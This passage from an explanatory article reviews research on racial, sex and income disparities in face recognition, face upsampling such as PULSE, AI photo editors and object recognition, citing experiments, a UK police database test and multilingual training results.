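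In a NIST news release, Grother called the results for algorithms developed in Asia "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data may help, but he stressed that the study had not examined causes. His team didn't train any algorithms, and a developer's location is only a stand-in for the contents of its training set. Teams in different countries may also test their programs on different faces and tune them accordingly. The pattern did not extend to sex, as most of the algorithms had false positive rates two to five times as high for women as for men.

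### Experiments with the racial mix

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the training data and keep everything else the same. Cavazos and colleagues describe one of the earliest, in which researchers trained a simple type of neural network on either mostly white or mostly Asian faces. In both cases, it identified faces from the majority group more accurately. About a decade later, another team found racial differences in models that learned their features from training data, but not in models whose features programmers had fixed in advance.

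Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, ran a modern version. They started from a public collection of 7,000 people from each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained the same network design on every combination of the groups, from one group alone to all four, and tested each network on pairs of photographs from another collection. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. The results for leaving out one group at a time are the most direct evidence about missing data:

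| Group left out of training | Accuracy on that group after training on all four | Accuracy on that group after training without it |
|---|---|---|
| African | 94.85% | 83.05% |
| Asian | 94.37% | 85.60% |
| Caucasian | 96.97% | 92.08% |
| Indian | 95.48% | 92.05% |

Leaving out African faces more than tripled the errors on them. In each case, accuracy on the three remaining groups changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, so the smaller training set can't explain the drop in accuracy on the excluded group. Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest that accuracy fell most on African faces because they were the least similar to the other three groups, which left the network with little relevant material to learn from.

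They also tested the crowding explanation, though not under that name. For each network and group, they calculated how different two faces could be and still count as a match, if only 0.1% of pairs of strangers were allowed to match. Networks trained on one group could use the loosest limit for that group, so they placed its most similar strangers farther apart than those in the groups they hadn't trained on. Networks trained equally on all four groups had similar limits for each.

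Training on equal numbers of people from each racial group still didn't produce equal accuracy. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues used the same two collections to compare 89 racial mixes in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. With a quarter of the people from each group, accuracy was 80.7% on Caucasian faces and 71.7% on African faces, a gap of 9 points. Raising the African share to 30% and cutting the other three to about 23% each narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups to 7.6 points, with almost no change in average accuracy. The mix with the highest average accuracy was 75% African and 25% Caucasian, with no Asian or Indian faces.

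These results are good evidence against treating an equal split as the ideal, but they don't identify a better mix. Fairly similar mixes sometimes gave quite different gaps, which suggests chance played a part. The training sets were also small. Kolla and Savadamuthu's experiment used more than a million images, and the balanced network's best and worst groups were only 2.6 points apart.

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained networks on one group at a time. In their main results, the network trained only on African faces scored 85.5% on African faces, and the next-best single-group network scored 71.5%. But the network trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian faces, less than the networks trained only on Caucasian faces (76.4%) or only on African faces (75.0%). In Kolla and Savadamuthu's study, by contrast, the Asian-trained network was the best of the four on Asian faces, by more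 than ten points. How the photographs were prepared may explain the difference. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training collection than in the test collection, while Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned all the faces first.

The number of people in each group is also an incomplete measure of coverage. In another experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues enlarged one group's share of a dataset either by adding photographs of people already in it or by adding new people, with the same total number of photographs either way. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy much more than adding new people did in all but one comparison, and it often helped other groups too.

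A large, unbalanced dataset can produce a more accurate network than a smaller balanced one, even for the groups it underrepresents. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a network on about 5 million images, of which 76.3% were Caucasian and only 2.6% Indian. It was more accurate for all four groups than the network trained on the balanced collection. Accuracy on Indian faces rose from 95.5% to 97.3%, although the larger collection contained fewer of them. But the advantage was greatest for Caucasian faces. The network made 3.7 times as many errors on Asian faces as on Caucasian faces, compared with 1.9 times for the network trained on balanced data.

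Women make up only about 1.6% of the African faces in the test collection, according to an automated count by Kolla and Savadamuthu, compared with more than a quarter of the faces in each of the other groups. All of these experiments therefore give almost no information about Black women, who have some of the highest false match rates in other tests.

### Equal accuracy without balanced data

Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, tested four programs on 53,231 US mugshots of African-American and white people. One was a network whose training set had, by their estimate, five or six white people for every African American. They measured the gap between its average score for two photos of the same person and its average score for photos of two different people, relative to the spread of the scores. The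 gap was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people, so the network distinguished African-American faces at least as well as white faces. One of the two commercial programs was also more accurate for African Americans when each group had its own cut-off score for a match.

With the same cut-off for both groups, however, all four programs produced more false matches for African Americans and generally fewer false negatives. This is because pairs of photographs of African Americans received higher similarity scores, whether they showed the same person or two strangers. Separate cut-offs would have equalised the false match rates, so more training data might not have been needed to correct the difference. But separate cut-offs require assigning each person to a group, and for some people any assignment would be wrong or arbitrary.

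Balancing the sexes hasn't equalised accuracy either. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations* describes experiments in which Albiero and colleagues trained networks on the same number of people and photographs but varied the share of women. They set the cut-off so that one pair of strangers in 100,000 would pass, then measured how many same-person pairs the network matched. These are their results for white people's mugshots:

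| Share of women in training | Men matched correctly | Women matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% |

Leaving women out of the training data clearly hurt accuracy for women, but raising their share from half to all of the data hardly helped. Even a network trained on data that was three-quarters female was more accurate for men. The team also balanced a larger dataset by discarding about half of the men's photographs. With the most accurate training method, this slightly lowered accuracy on mugshots for both sexes.

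These findings are compatible with the leave-one-out experiment if having enough training data from each group matters more here than having equal amounts. Once each group has enough, other causes may explain most of the remaining gap.

One of those causes is hair. In the mugshots that Albiero and colleagues used, the face filled 45–70% of the picture for most men but 25–45% for most women, partly because women's hairstyles more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. When the team compared pictures with about the same area of visible face, false negatives for African-American and white women fell to the men's level or slightly below, but false matches were still more common for women. Differences in the width, height and proportions of the face didn't explain the gap between the sexes.

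The evidence that dark skin causes false matches is weak, although the explanation is popular. In later experiments described in the same review, Krishnapriya and colleagues looked only at African-American men. They compared the pairs of strangers with the highest similarity scores, which are the most likely to cause false matches, with ordinary pairs. The two sets had almost the same range of skin tones.

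Lighting may matter more. In a 2019 study, about 48% of the African-American mugshots met the standard for travel documents, compared with 57% of the white ones, and brightness seemed to be the main reason. The researchers speculate that photographers don't adjust the lighting to the sitter's skin, much as the film labs printed everyone's pictures with one setting. Better photographs wouldn't remove the whole difference, because the two groups' scores still differed when the team used only photographs that met the standard.

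### The UK Police National Database

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns possible matches for officers to check. The Home Office commissioned a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* presented the results in October 2025.

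The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. With no cut-off, the software was almost perfect. It ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then searched for volunteers who were not in the database and counted how often the software returned somebody anyway. The answer depended heavily on the cut-off:

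| Cut-off | Right person found, all groups | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

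At a match threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 0.04% of searches for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate for white women was only 0.1%, so neither race nor sex alone accounts for the pattern. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their exact rate is uncertain, but the difference from Black men is too large to attribute to chance.

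A cut-off of 0.90 removed all the false positives in the test, but the software then missed more true matches. Among the volunteers who were in the database, it found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

A false positive mainly affects the person in the database who resembles the suspect, and who may become a suspect too. That person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the suspect, so the risk also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a cut-off of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly ranked first. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9%, while white men's rose from 4% to 29%.

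The report does not establish that the training data caused these differences, because the laboratory didn't examine Cognitec's training data or compare the software with a version trained on other faces. Crowding is a plausible explanation for the false positives, but the test can't show whether the crowding came from missing data or from something else. Unequal numbers of photographs in the searched database can't explain the differences, because the laboratory included the same number from each group.

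Police chiefs had learned of the problem a year earlier. By September 2024, a review by the laboratory had found that the software made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher cut-off for matches, which greatly reduced these differences but also lowered the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

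The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. The laboratory's test can't show this either. Its photographs were generally good, and pictures from real investigations may be worse, so a strict cut-off could miss a larger share of true matches in practice. But the real database is about 100 times as large as the test's, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

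The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off the police were using in late 2025. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Home Office said that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it.

It also said that it had bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", which it planned to test early in 2026 and expected to put into use that year. Whether a test finds statistically significant bias depends on the cut-off and on how many people took part. At a cut-off of 0.85, the old software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women, yet the laboratory did not consider the differences between groups at that setting statistically significant.

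## Photo reconstruction that turned Barack Obama into a white man

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that makes sharp faces from blurry ones. The program produced a white man's face. AI researchers argued over whether the cause was the training data or the way the program chose among possible faces. Later experiments showed that the data largely determines which kind of face is the default, and the method affects how often the program produces that kind of face.

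### How PULSE makes a face

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for enlarging pictures as small as 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024. Each input pixel has to become 4,096 output pixels but gives little more than their average colour, so a huge number of sharp faces would shrink to the same small picture.

Earlier programs dealt with this by minimising squared error. The result is a weighted average of all the faces that fit, like the guess of 10.5 in the example of a hundred people, and it looks blurred.

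Menon's team, at Duke University, wanted a single realistic face instead. They used StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. PULSE has no training of its own. It searches through StyleGAN's possible outputs:

1. It picks a random list of numbers, and StyleGAN turns the list into a face.
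2. It shrinks that face to the size of the input and measures how far the two small pictures differ.
3. It adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the difference.
4. It repeats the last two steps 100 times, which takes about five seconds, and returns the resulting face.

The measure that guides the search is the *downscaling loss*:

**downscaling loss = distance between the generated face, once shrunk, and the blurry input**

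This formula doesn't include the original photograph, so a picture of the wrong person can have a loss of zero. The search also stays close to number lists like those StyleGAN received in training, because other lists tend to produce distorted faces or no face at all. PULSE can therefore return only what StyleGAN readily produces. In AI Weirdness' *Depixellation or hallucination* (2020), PULSE turns a blurred plush giraffe into a human face with orange skin and glowing blue eyes.

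### The altered faces

Most people could still recognise Obama in the pixelated picture. PULSE returned a man with white skin, blue eyes and brown hair, according to The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020). Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine-learning engineer, ran the code on pictures of himself and the politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and got white-looking faces. Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem* describes the same result for the actress Lucy Liu. In examples collected by VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, PULSE made Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. Sachit Menon, who is Indian, told The Register that PULSE sometimes worked on his own picture but often made him white.

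Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, measured how common such changes were. They generated faces from several groups with StyleGAN2, a newer generator trained on the same Flickr photographs. They shrank these faces to 32 by 32 pixels, ran PULSE on them, and used an automatic classifier to compare each result with the original. According to the classifier, PULSE changed the race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces. It also removed glasses from 89.8% of the faces that had them, but added glasses to only 0.3% of the others. It made 29.5% of old faces young and 3.3% of young faces old.

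This form of false normalisation is harder to notice because the output is a sharp, plausible face. Ness told Vice that the Obama picture made the problem clear because people knew who was in the blurry version.

### The dispute over the cause

Menon's team acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others. "This bias is likely inherited from the dataset StyleGAN was trained on," they wrote, adding that there could be other factors (The Verge, *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)*, 2020).

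Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded to the Obama picture by tweeting that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, objected: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun replied that he hadn't meant to make a general claim. He wrote, in a tweet quoted by The Gradient, that in this case "the bias clearly comes from the data".

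LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. LeCun was explaining why the faces came out white, while Gebru was concerned with the harm AI systems do and who is responsible for it, which also depends on what researchers choose to build and test. The team had tested PULSE on CelebA HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs in which almost 90% of the people are white. Suresh and Guttag would call this evaluation bias. Alex Damian told The Register that a test set with more people of colour would have exposed the problem. Deborah Raji, a researcher in AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test for it was negligence. Fabian Offert, whose essay The Gradient quotes, questioned why the team had used faces at all, since they also hoped to apply the method to microscope and satellite images.

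Mario Klingemann, an AI artist, disagreed with LeCun on the technical point. He used the same StyleGAN model and the same pixelated picture of Obama, but ran his own version of the search from different random starting points. He got more varied faces, including more that weren't white, and concluded that PULSE's search was at fault. He also warned against judging an algorithm by a few samples, which applies to his own test too.

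Menon and colleagues tested several explanations in a section they added to their paper. Trying many random starting points and letting the search use different ranges of StyleGAN's inputs both seemed to have no effect. The remaining explanation was StyleGAN itself, and they cite an analysis of its output in which 72.6% of the faces were white, 13.8% Asian, 10.1% Black and 3.4% Indian. Their result on starting points seems to conflict with Klingemann's, but they give no figures for theirs, and Klingemann was using his own search method.

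*Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, misreports a set of figures from the added section. It says the researchers trained their system on a more diverse dataset, and that its "accuracy with respect to race" then ranged from 79% to 90%. The researchers didn't retrain anything, and the figures don't measure whether PULSE preserved a person's race.

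The team wanted to know whether StyleGAN lacked matching faces for some groups. They took 100 photographs per group from FairFace, a dataset with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, and ran PULSE five times on each. They counted how often it found any face that, when shrunk, matched the blurry input within the permitted error. A run could count as a success even if it turned a Black woman into a white man. The success rate was 79.2% for Black people, 83.4% for white people, 90.2% for Latino people and about 87% for the other four groups. These differences were too small to explain the whitening, and white people had the second-lowest rate.

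These results suggest that the Obama picture was mainly a default error. StyleGAN could produce Black faces, and Tan and colleagues could get them from its successor on demand, but the search usually ended at a white face. The blurry input contained some evidence of skin colour but only partly revealed the person's racial group, because a pale face in dim light can shrink to much the same pixels as a darker face in bright light.

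### Choosing the most likely face or sampling

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, framed the dispute as a mathematical question. Suppose 80% of the pictures are of dogs and 20% are of cats, and a blurry input gives no information about which animal it shows. A program that always returns the most likely animal will return a dog every time, while one that samples in proportion to probability will return a cat 20% of the time.

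As in the example of a hundred people, a weak hint doesn't change the first program's answer. If cats are twice as likely as dogs to produce a certain blur, we multiply each animal's share by how readily it produces that blur:

**dog : cat = 0.8 × 1 : 0.2 × 2 = 2 : 1**

The picture is still twice as likely to show a dog. If no blur favours cats by more than two to one, a program designed for accuracy will never return a cat.

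Jalal and colleagues define four conditions for what a fair program should do instead. In the table, *x* is the true picture, *y* is the blurry input, *x̂* (pronounced "x-hat") is the reconstruction, and Pr means "the probability that". The letters *c* and *d* stand for any two groups, and a vertical bar means "given that".

| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Representation demographic parity | Members of every group have the same chance of coming back as members of their own group | Pr(*x̂* in *c* \| *x* in *c*) is the same for every *c* |
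| Proportional representation | Each group has the same share of the outputs as of the inputs | Pr(*x̂* in *c*) = Pr(*x* in *c*) |
| Conditional proportional representation | The shares also match among all the pictures that produce the same blur | Pr(*x̂* in *c* \| *y*) = Pr(*x* in *c* \| *y*) for every *y* |
| Symmetric pairwise error | As many cats come back as dogs as dogs come back as cats | Pr(*x̂* in *c* and *x* in *d*) = Pr(*x̂* in *d* and *x* in *c*) |

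Sampling in proportion to probability, which Jalal and colleagues call *posterior sampling*, satisfies the last three conditions. It can't generally satisfy the first as well. The uninformative blur shows why:

| Rule | Dogs returned as dogs | Cats returned as cats | Cats among the outputs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely animal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Sampling in proportion | 80% | 20% | 20% | 68% |
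| Even chance of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only choosing between a cat and a dog with even odds treats the two equally, but then half the outputs are cats when only a fifth of the inputs were. Jalal and colleagues prove that treating groups equally and keeping their proportions the same always conflict when one group is a majority and the program can't perfectly distinguish it from the others.

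Whether a program satisfies the first condition also depends on how people are grouped. Suppose white, South Asian and East Asian people all have the same chance of being reconstructed as members of their own group. If someone then merges the two Asian groups, a South Asian person reconstructed as East Asian counts as a success instead of an error, so the rate for Asian people rises above the rate for white people. A program therefore can't satisfy the condition for both groupings if it sometimes confuses the two Asian groups. Posterior sampling satisfies the other three conditions for any grouping because it doesn't use groups.

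### The experiment with cats and dogs

To test this, Jalal and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on different mixes of cat and dog pictures. They compared PULSE with a form of posterior sampling that changes the picture in small steps towards more probable ones, but adds random noise at each step so that it doesn't always end at the same place. The test pictures had the same mix of animals as the training data, and a classifier counted how many came back as the wrong animal:

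| Training mix | Test pictures | Size of input | Errors by PULSE | Errors by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 1 × 1 pixel | 113 cats, 58 dogs | 102 cats, 106 dogs |
| 20% cats, 80% dogs | 125 cats, 500 dogs | 8 × 8 pixels | 101 cats, 10 dogs | 70 cats, 59 dogs |
| 80% cats, 20% dogs | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 1 × 1 pixel | 0 cats, 125 dogs | 115 cats, 96 dogs |
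| 80% cats, 20% dogs | 500 cats, 125 dogs | 8 × 8 pixels | 1 cat, 123 dogs | 71 cats, 94 dogs |

A single pixel gives almost no information about the animal, so perfect sampling should make about 100 errors on each species, and the actual counts were close to that. After training on mostly dogs, PULSE still produced some cats from single pixels, so it doesn't always return the most likely animal. But cats made up only about 11% of those outputs, roughly half their share of the training data. When cats were the majority of the training data, PULSE produced almost no dogs, so the problem wasn't that cats are harder to reconstruct.

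Sampling equalises the number of errors in each group, so when there are two groups, the minority always has the higher error rate, as Jalal and colleagues acknowledge. With 8 × 8 inputs and a dog majority, sampling got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs. Giving both groups equal weight in the generator would fix this, but the developer would then have to decide what the groups are.

Sampling also doesn't add information about the person in the picture. Users can run the program again until a face looks right, but then they supply the missing information themselves. The four conditions also don't cover quality. The program could meet all of them even if it badly distorted every minority face because the generator had too few examples. Sampling can make the program default to the most common kind of face less often, but it can't make up for those missing examples.

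Tan and colleagues found that images from the generator StyleGAN2 were more unbalanced than its training photographs for all seven traits they checked, including race, age and glasses. Even perfect sampling from such a generator would reproduce that imbalance.

### Retraining on balanced faces

Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues ran the retraining experiment that some people thought Menon's team had done, and reported it in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024). They trained five upsampling methods on FairFace's set of about 87,000 photographs, which is roughly balanced by race. They then trained the same methods on about 20,000 of those photographs, chosen so that more than 80% showed white people, as in common celebrity datasets.

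The test used 1,400 faces, 200 from each of seven groups, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. These are the shares of faces that came back as a different race, according to an automatic classifier:

| Method | Trained on mostly white faces | Trained on balanced faces |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp, which learns to go directly from a blurry picture to the generator's numbers | 56% | 37% |
| A version of pSp designed to be fairer | 46% | 30% |
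| Posterior sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM, which gradually turns noise into a picture | 68% | 36% |

With mostly white training data, error rates ranged from 33% to 68% depending on the method. The training data also mattered, especially for DDRM, which went from the worst result to nearly the best with a balanced set. That set was more than four times as large, which may explain part of the improvement. The classifier was about 71% accurate on FairFace, although the team tested only faces whose originals the classifier had labeled correctly.

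A second test used images close to the uninformative blur in the example. The team averaged the faces in each racial group, shrank each average to 4 by 4 pixels, and had three of the methods reconstruct each one 100 times. After training on mostly white faces, PULSE produced white faces about 97% of the time and posterior sampling about 71%, judging by the team's imbalance scores.

After training on balanced faces, PULSE produced no white faces, and almost all its outputs were Southeast Asian or Latino. Balancing the data changed PULSE's default but didn't remove it, which supports both LeCun's claim about the data and Klingemann's suspicion of the search method. Posterior sampling and DDRM came much closer to equal shares, although both still produced far too few Black faces. Posterior sampling also tended to make blurry pictures, which gives developers who want sharp results a reason to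 avoid it.

### Newer restorers and editors

Newer programs still have to guess at missing detail. According to *IQPFR* (2025), which introduces a method for restoring damaged pictures of faces, no such method can preserve identity perfectly, because many sharp faces fit the same poor picture. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) reports racial bias in neural compression, which uses a neural network to store a picture in a very small file and rebuild it later. Storing a picture this way could therefore change a face even if nobody asked for an edit.

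*FLUID* (2025) describes a way to disguise people's identities in photographs. It reports that the method occasionally made minority faces look white and gave babies adult features. It attributes these failures partly to the celebrity photographs used in training, but gives no figures for how often they happened.

The most detailed recent test, *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), covered FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, three downloadable editors that change a photograph according to written instructions. It used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two sexes and six age bands. Each editor applied 20 instructions to every portrait, such as to show the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin colour or sex.

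Two AI models scored the 5,040 results. By their scores, the editors lightened the skin in 62–71% of the pictures. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The person's apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of white people.

The evidence is stronger for the difference between racial groups than for the overall amount of lightening. Seo and colleagues also had people score 500 of the pictures on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin. The human averages for the three editors were 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI models' averages for the same pictures were 3.46 to 3.64. But the human scores also showed that skin tone changed by different amounts for different racial groups. Each group had only 12 portraits, so the exact percentages may not hold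 for other people's photographs.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found little or no bias by skin tone or sex in how well most models carried out the requested edits. But overediting differed significantly by sex or skin tone on one of its two collections of faces, and most models did worse on older people. These results are compatible with those of Seo and colleagues, since an editor can follow an instruction equally well for everyone and still make more unwanted changes to some people's faces.

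Seo and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so they don't attribute the lightening to it. They also tested adding a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, nose and hair, to the instructions for FLUX.2-dev. On a five-point scale of racial change, this lowered the average score by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The improvement suggests a default error, although the photograph already contained everything in the description. The longer instructions also made the editors somewhat worse at the requested edit, and the extra work fell to the people whose faces were most likely to change.

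## Object recognition trained on photographs of richer homes

Object recognition programs name the things in a photograph. Most of the pictures in their early training sets came from North America and Europe, and the programs make more mistakes on household objects in poorer homes. Training on captioned pictures from around the world somewhat narrows the gap in accuracy between rich and poor homes, but it remains in recent models. Part of the gap comes from differences between the objects themselves, and part comes from English labels that don't fit what the photographs show.

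### How a program learns "soap"

A program learns to recognise soap from photographs labelled "soap". Anything that often appears in those photographs can help it predict the label, such as a pump bottle, a tap or white tiles. A correct label counts the same in training whether the program recognised the soap or the sink next to it.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of soap and 1,000 of cheese. In 990 of the soap photographs there is a sink or a bottle, and only 10 show a plain yellow block on a table. But 200 of the cheese photographs show a plain yellow block on a table. For a new picture of such a block, the training data gives these odds:

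**cheese : soap = 200 : 10 = 20 : 1**

The program will label a yellow block on a table as cheese, which is usually right for pictures like those in its training set. It will be wrong in a home where people keep yellow bars of soap on a table. Counting the photographs under each label wouldn't reveal the problem, because the training set has as many photographs of soap as of cheese, but too few of soap on a table.

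### Where the early photographs came from

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) examined two collections that developers often used for training, ImageNet (about 14 million pictures) and Open Images (about 9 million). The Google team could identify the country for only some of the pictures. Of those, about 45% in ImageNet came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. For Open Images, the figures were 32%, 2% and 1%.

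The team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A program trained on ImageNet often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. The researchers mapped which parts of the pictures had most influenced the label, and the maps highlighted the men's faces, so their clothes may not explain the mistake. The list of categories also reflected American life. The helpers in Hyderabad struggled to find anyone from their communities to illustrate "infielder", a baseball position.

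The test may have understated the problem. The helpers used web search to find the pictures, and the team used an image classifier to pick out relevant pictures for a second set, from 15 countries. Both steps could have left out pictures that image classifiers fail to recognise.

### The Dollar Street test

Dollar Street avoids this problem because photographers went into 264 homes across 54 countries and took pictures of the same kinds of everyday objects. They also recorded each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used 20,455 of these pictures, covering 117 categories, to test five commercial services (Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson) and a program trained on a public dataset from the Chinese company Tencent.

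Each program could make five guesses per picture, and human annotators judged whether any guess matched the label. All six programs did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The annotators all lived in the United States, which could have affected their judgements, although the researchers thought the effect was very small.

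Soap was one of the objects that caused trouble. These are some of the guesses that the commercial services made for two photographs of it:

| Service | Soap in Nepal, household income $288 a month | Soap in the UK, household income $1,890 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | food, cheese, bread | toilet, art, sink |
| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking | faucet, healthcare, lavatory |
| Google | food, dish, spam | liquid, water, bathroom accessory |
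| Amazon | food, sweets, burger | sink, bottle, sink faucet |
| Watson | food, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, toiletry, soap dispenser |

All five services identified the Nepalese soap as food. Only Watson identified soap in the British photograph, but the other four named things people keep in a bathroom. The surroundings in the British photograph apparently gave the programs strong clues that the Nepalese photograph lacked. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen.

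Country and income are hard to separate in these photographs. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) sorts a set of Dollar Street pictures into three income bands. The low-income band has 2,141 pictures from Africa and none from Europe. To isolate income, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2,221 pictures from India alone. Accuracy still rose with income, so differences between countries can't be the whole explanation.

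DeVries and colleagues suspected two causes. The training photographs came from too few places, and their collectors had usually searched the web in English. Searching the photo site Flickr for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi brought up visibly different pictures from the same search in English. But the team tested finished programs, so it couldn't check whether different training data would change the results.

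### Training on captions in many languages

Many newer programs learn from pictures and their captions on the web instead of from a fixed list of labels. Like face recognition programs, they compare lists of numbers, but one half of the model makes its list from a picture and the other half from a piece of text. Training raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers it for other captions. SigLIP, a widely used model of this type, has this loss for each pairing of a picture with a caption:

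**loss = log(1 + e^(z × (b − t × similarity)))**

Here *z* is 1 if the caption belongs to the picture and −1 if it doesn't, while *t* and *b* are numbers the model adjusts during training. To recognise an object, the model compares the picture with each candidate name and picks the most similar. Developers have often kept only pictures with English captions. If that removes most photographs of clay stoves, little in training will bring pictures of clay stoves closer to the word "stove".

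Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, tested the effect of this filter. The Google DeepMind team trained SigLIP models on three versions of the same web collection: English captions only, captions in all languages, and captions in all languages with the non-English ones machine-translated into English. Every model trained on 10 billion picture-caption pairs, and the team trained three models on each version to allow for chance. The average accuracies were:

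| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE (common objects from six world regions) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

These Dollar Street figures are lower than those from 2019 partly because the test is stricter. The model gets only one guess, and some pictures could reasonably fit more than one of the 96 labels.

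The average improvement on Dollar Street is small, but the poorest homes benefited most. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in homes with more than $1,998 a month and 29.9% in homes with less than $200, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Removing the English filter and training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap by about a sixth, to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for Africa and South America but fell for North America and Europe, so losses in richer homes may account for some of the narrowing.

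Recognition of landmarks improved more. The English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, while the model trained on all languages identified it correctly. The English-only model's error is an example of false normalisation, because it replaced the tower with the most similar building from the part of the world it had learned most about.

Training on all languages without translation hardly helped on Dollar Street, but it helped more on a test that used the picture half of each model to identify the country where a GeoDE photograph was taken, given ten examples per country. Accuracy was 16.4% for the English-only model and 26.3% for the untranslated worldwide one. The worldwide model had learned more about how places differ, but the Dollar Street test uses English object names, and fewer of that model's training captions were in English.

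Training on worldwide data lowered accuracy on ImageNet, where most of the pictures are Western. Each model trained on the same number of pairs, so worldwide material replaced English material. A developer who judged models by ImageNet alone would choose the English filter. Pouget and colleagues found that changing the order of training could avoid this loss. One model spent five-sixths of its training on translated worldwide data and the last sixth on English data. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points better.

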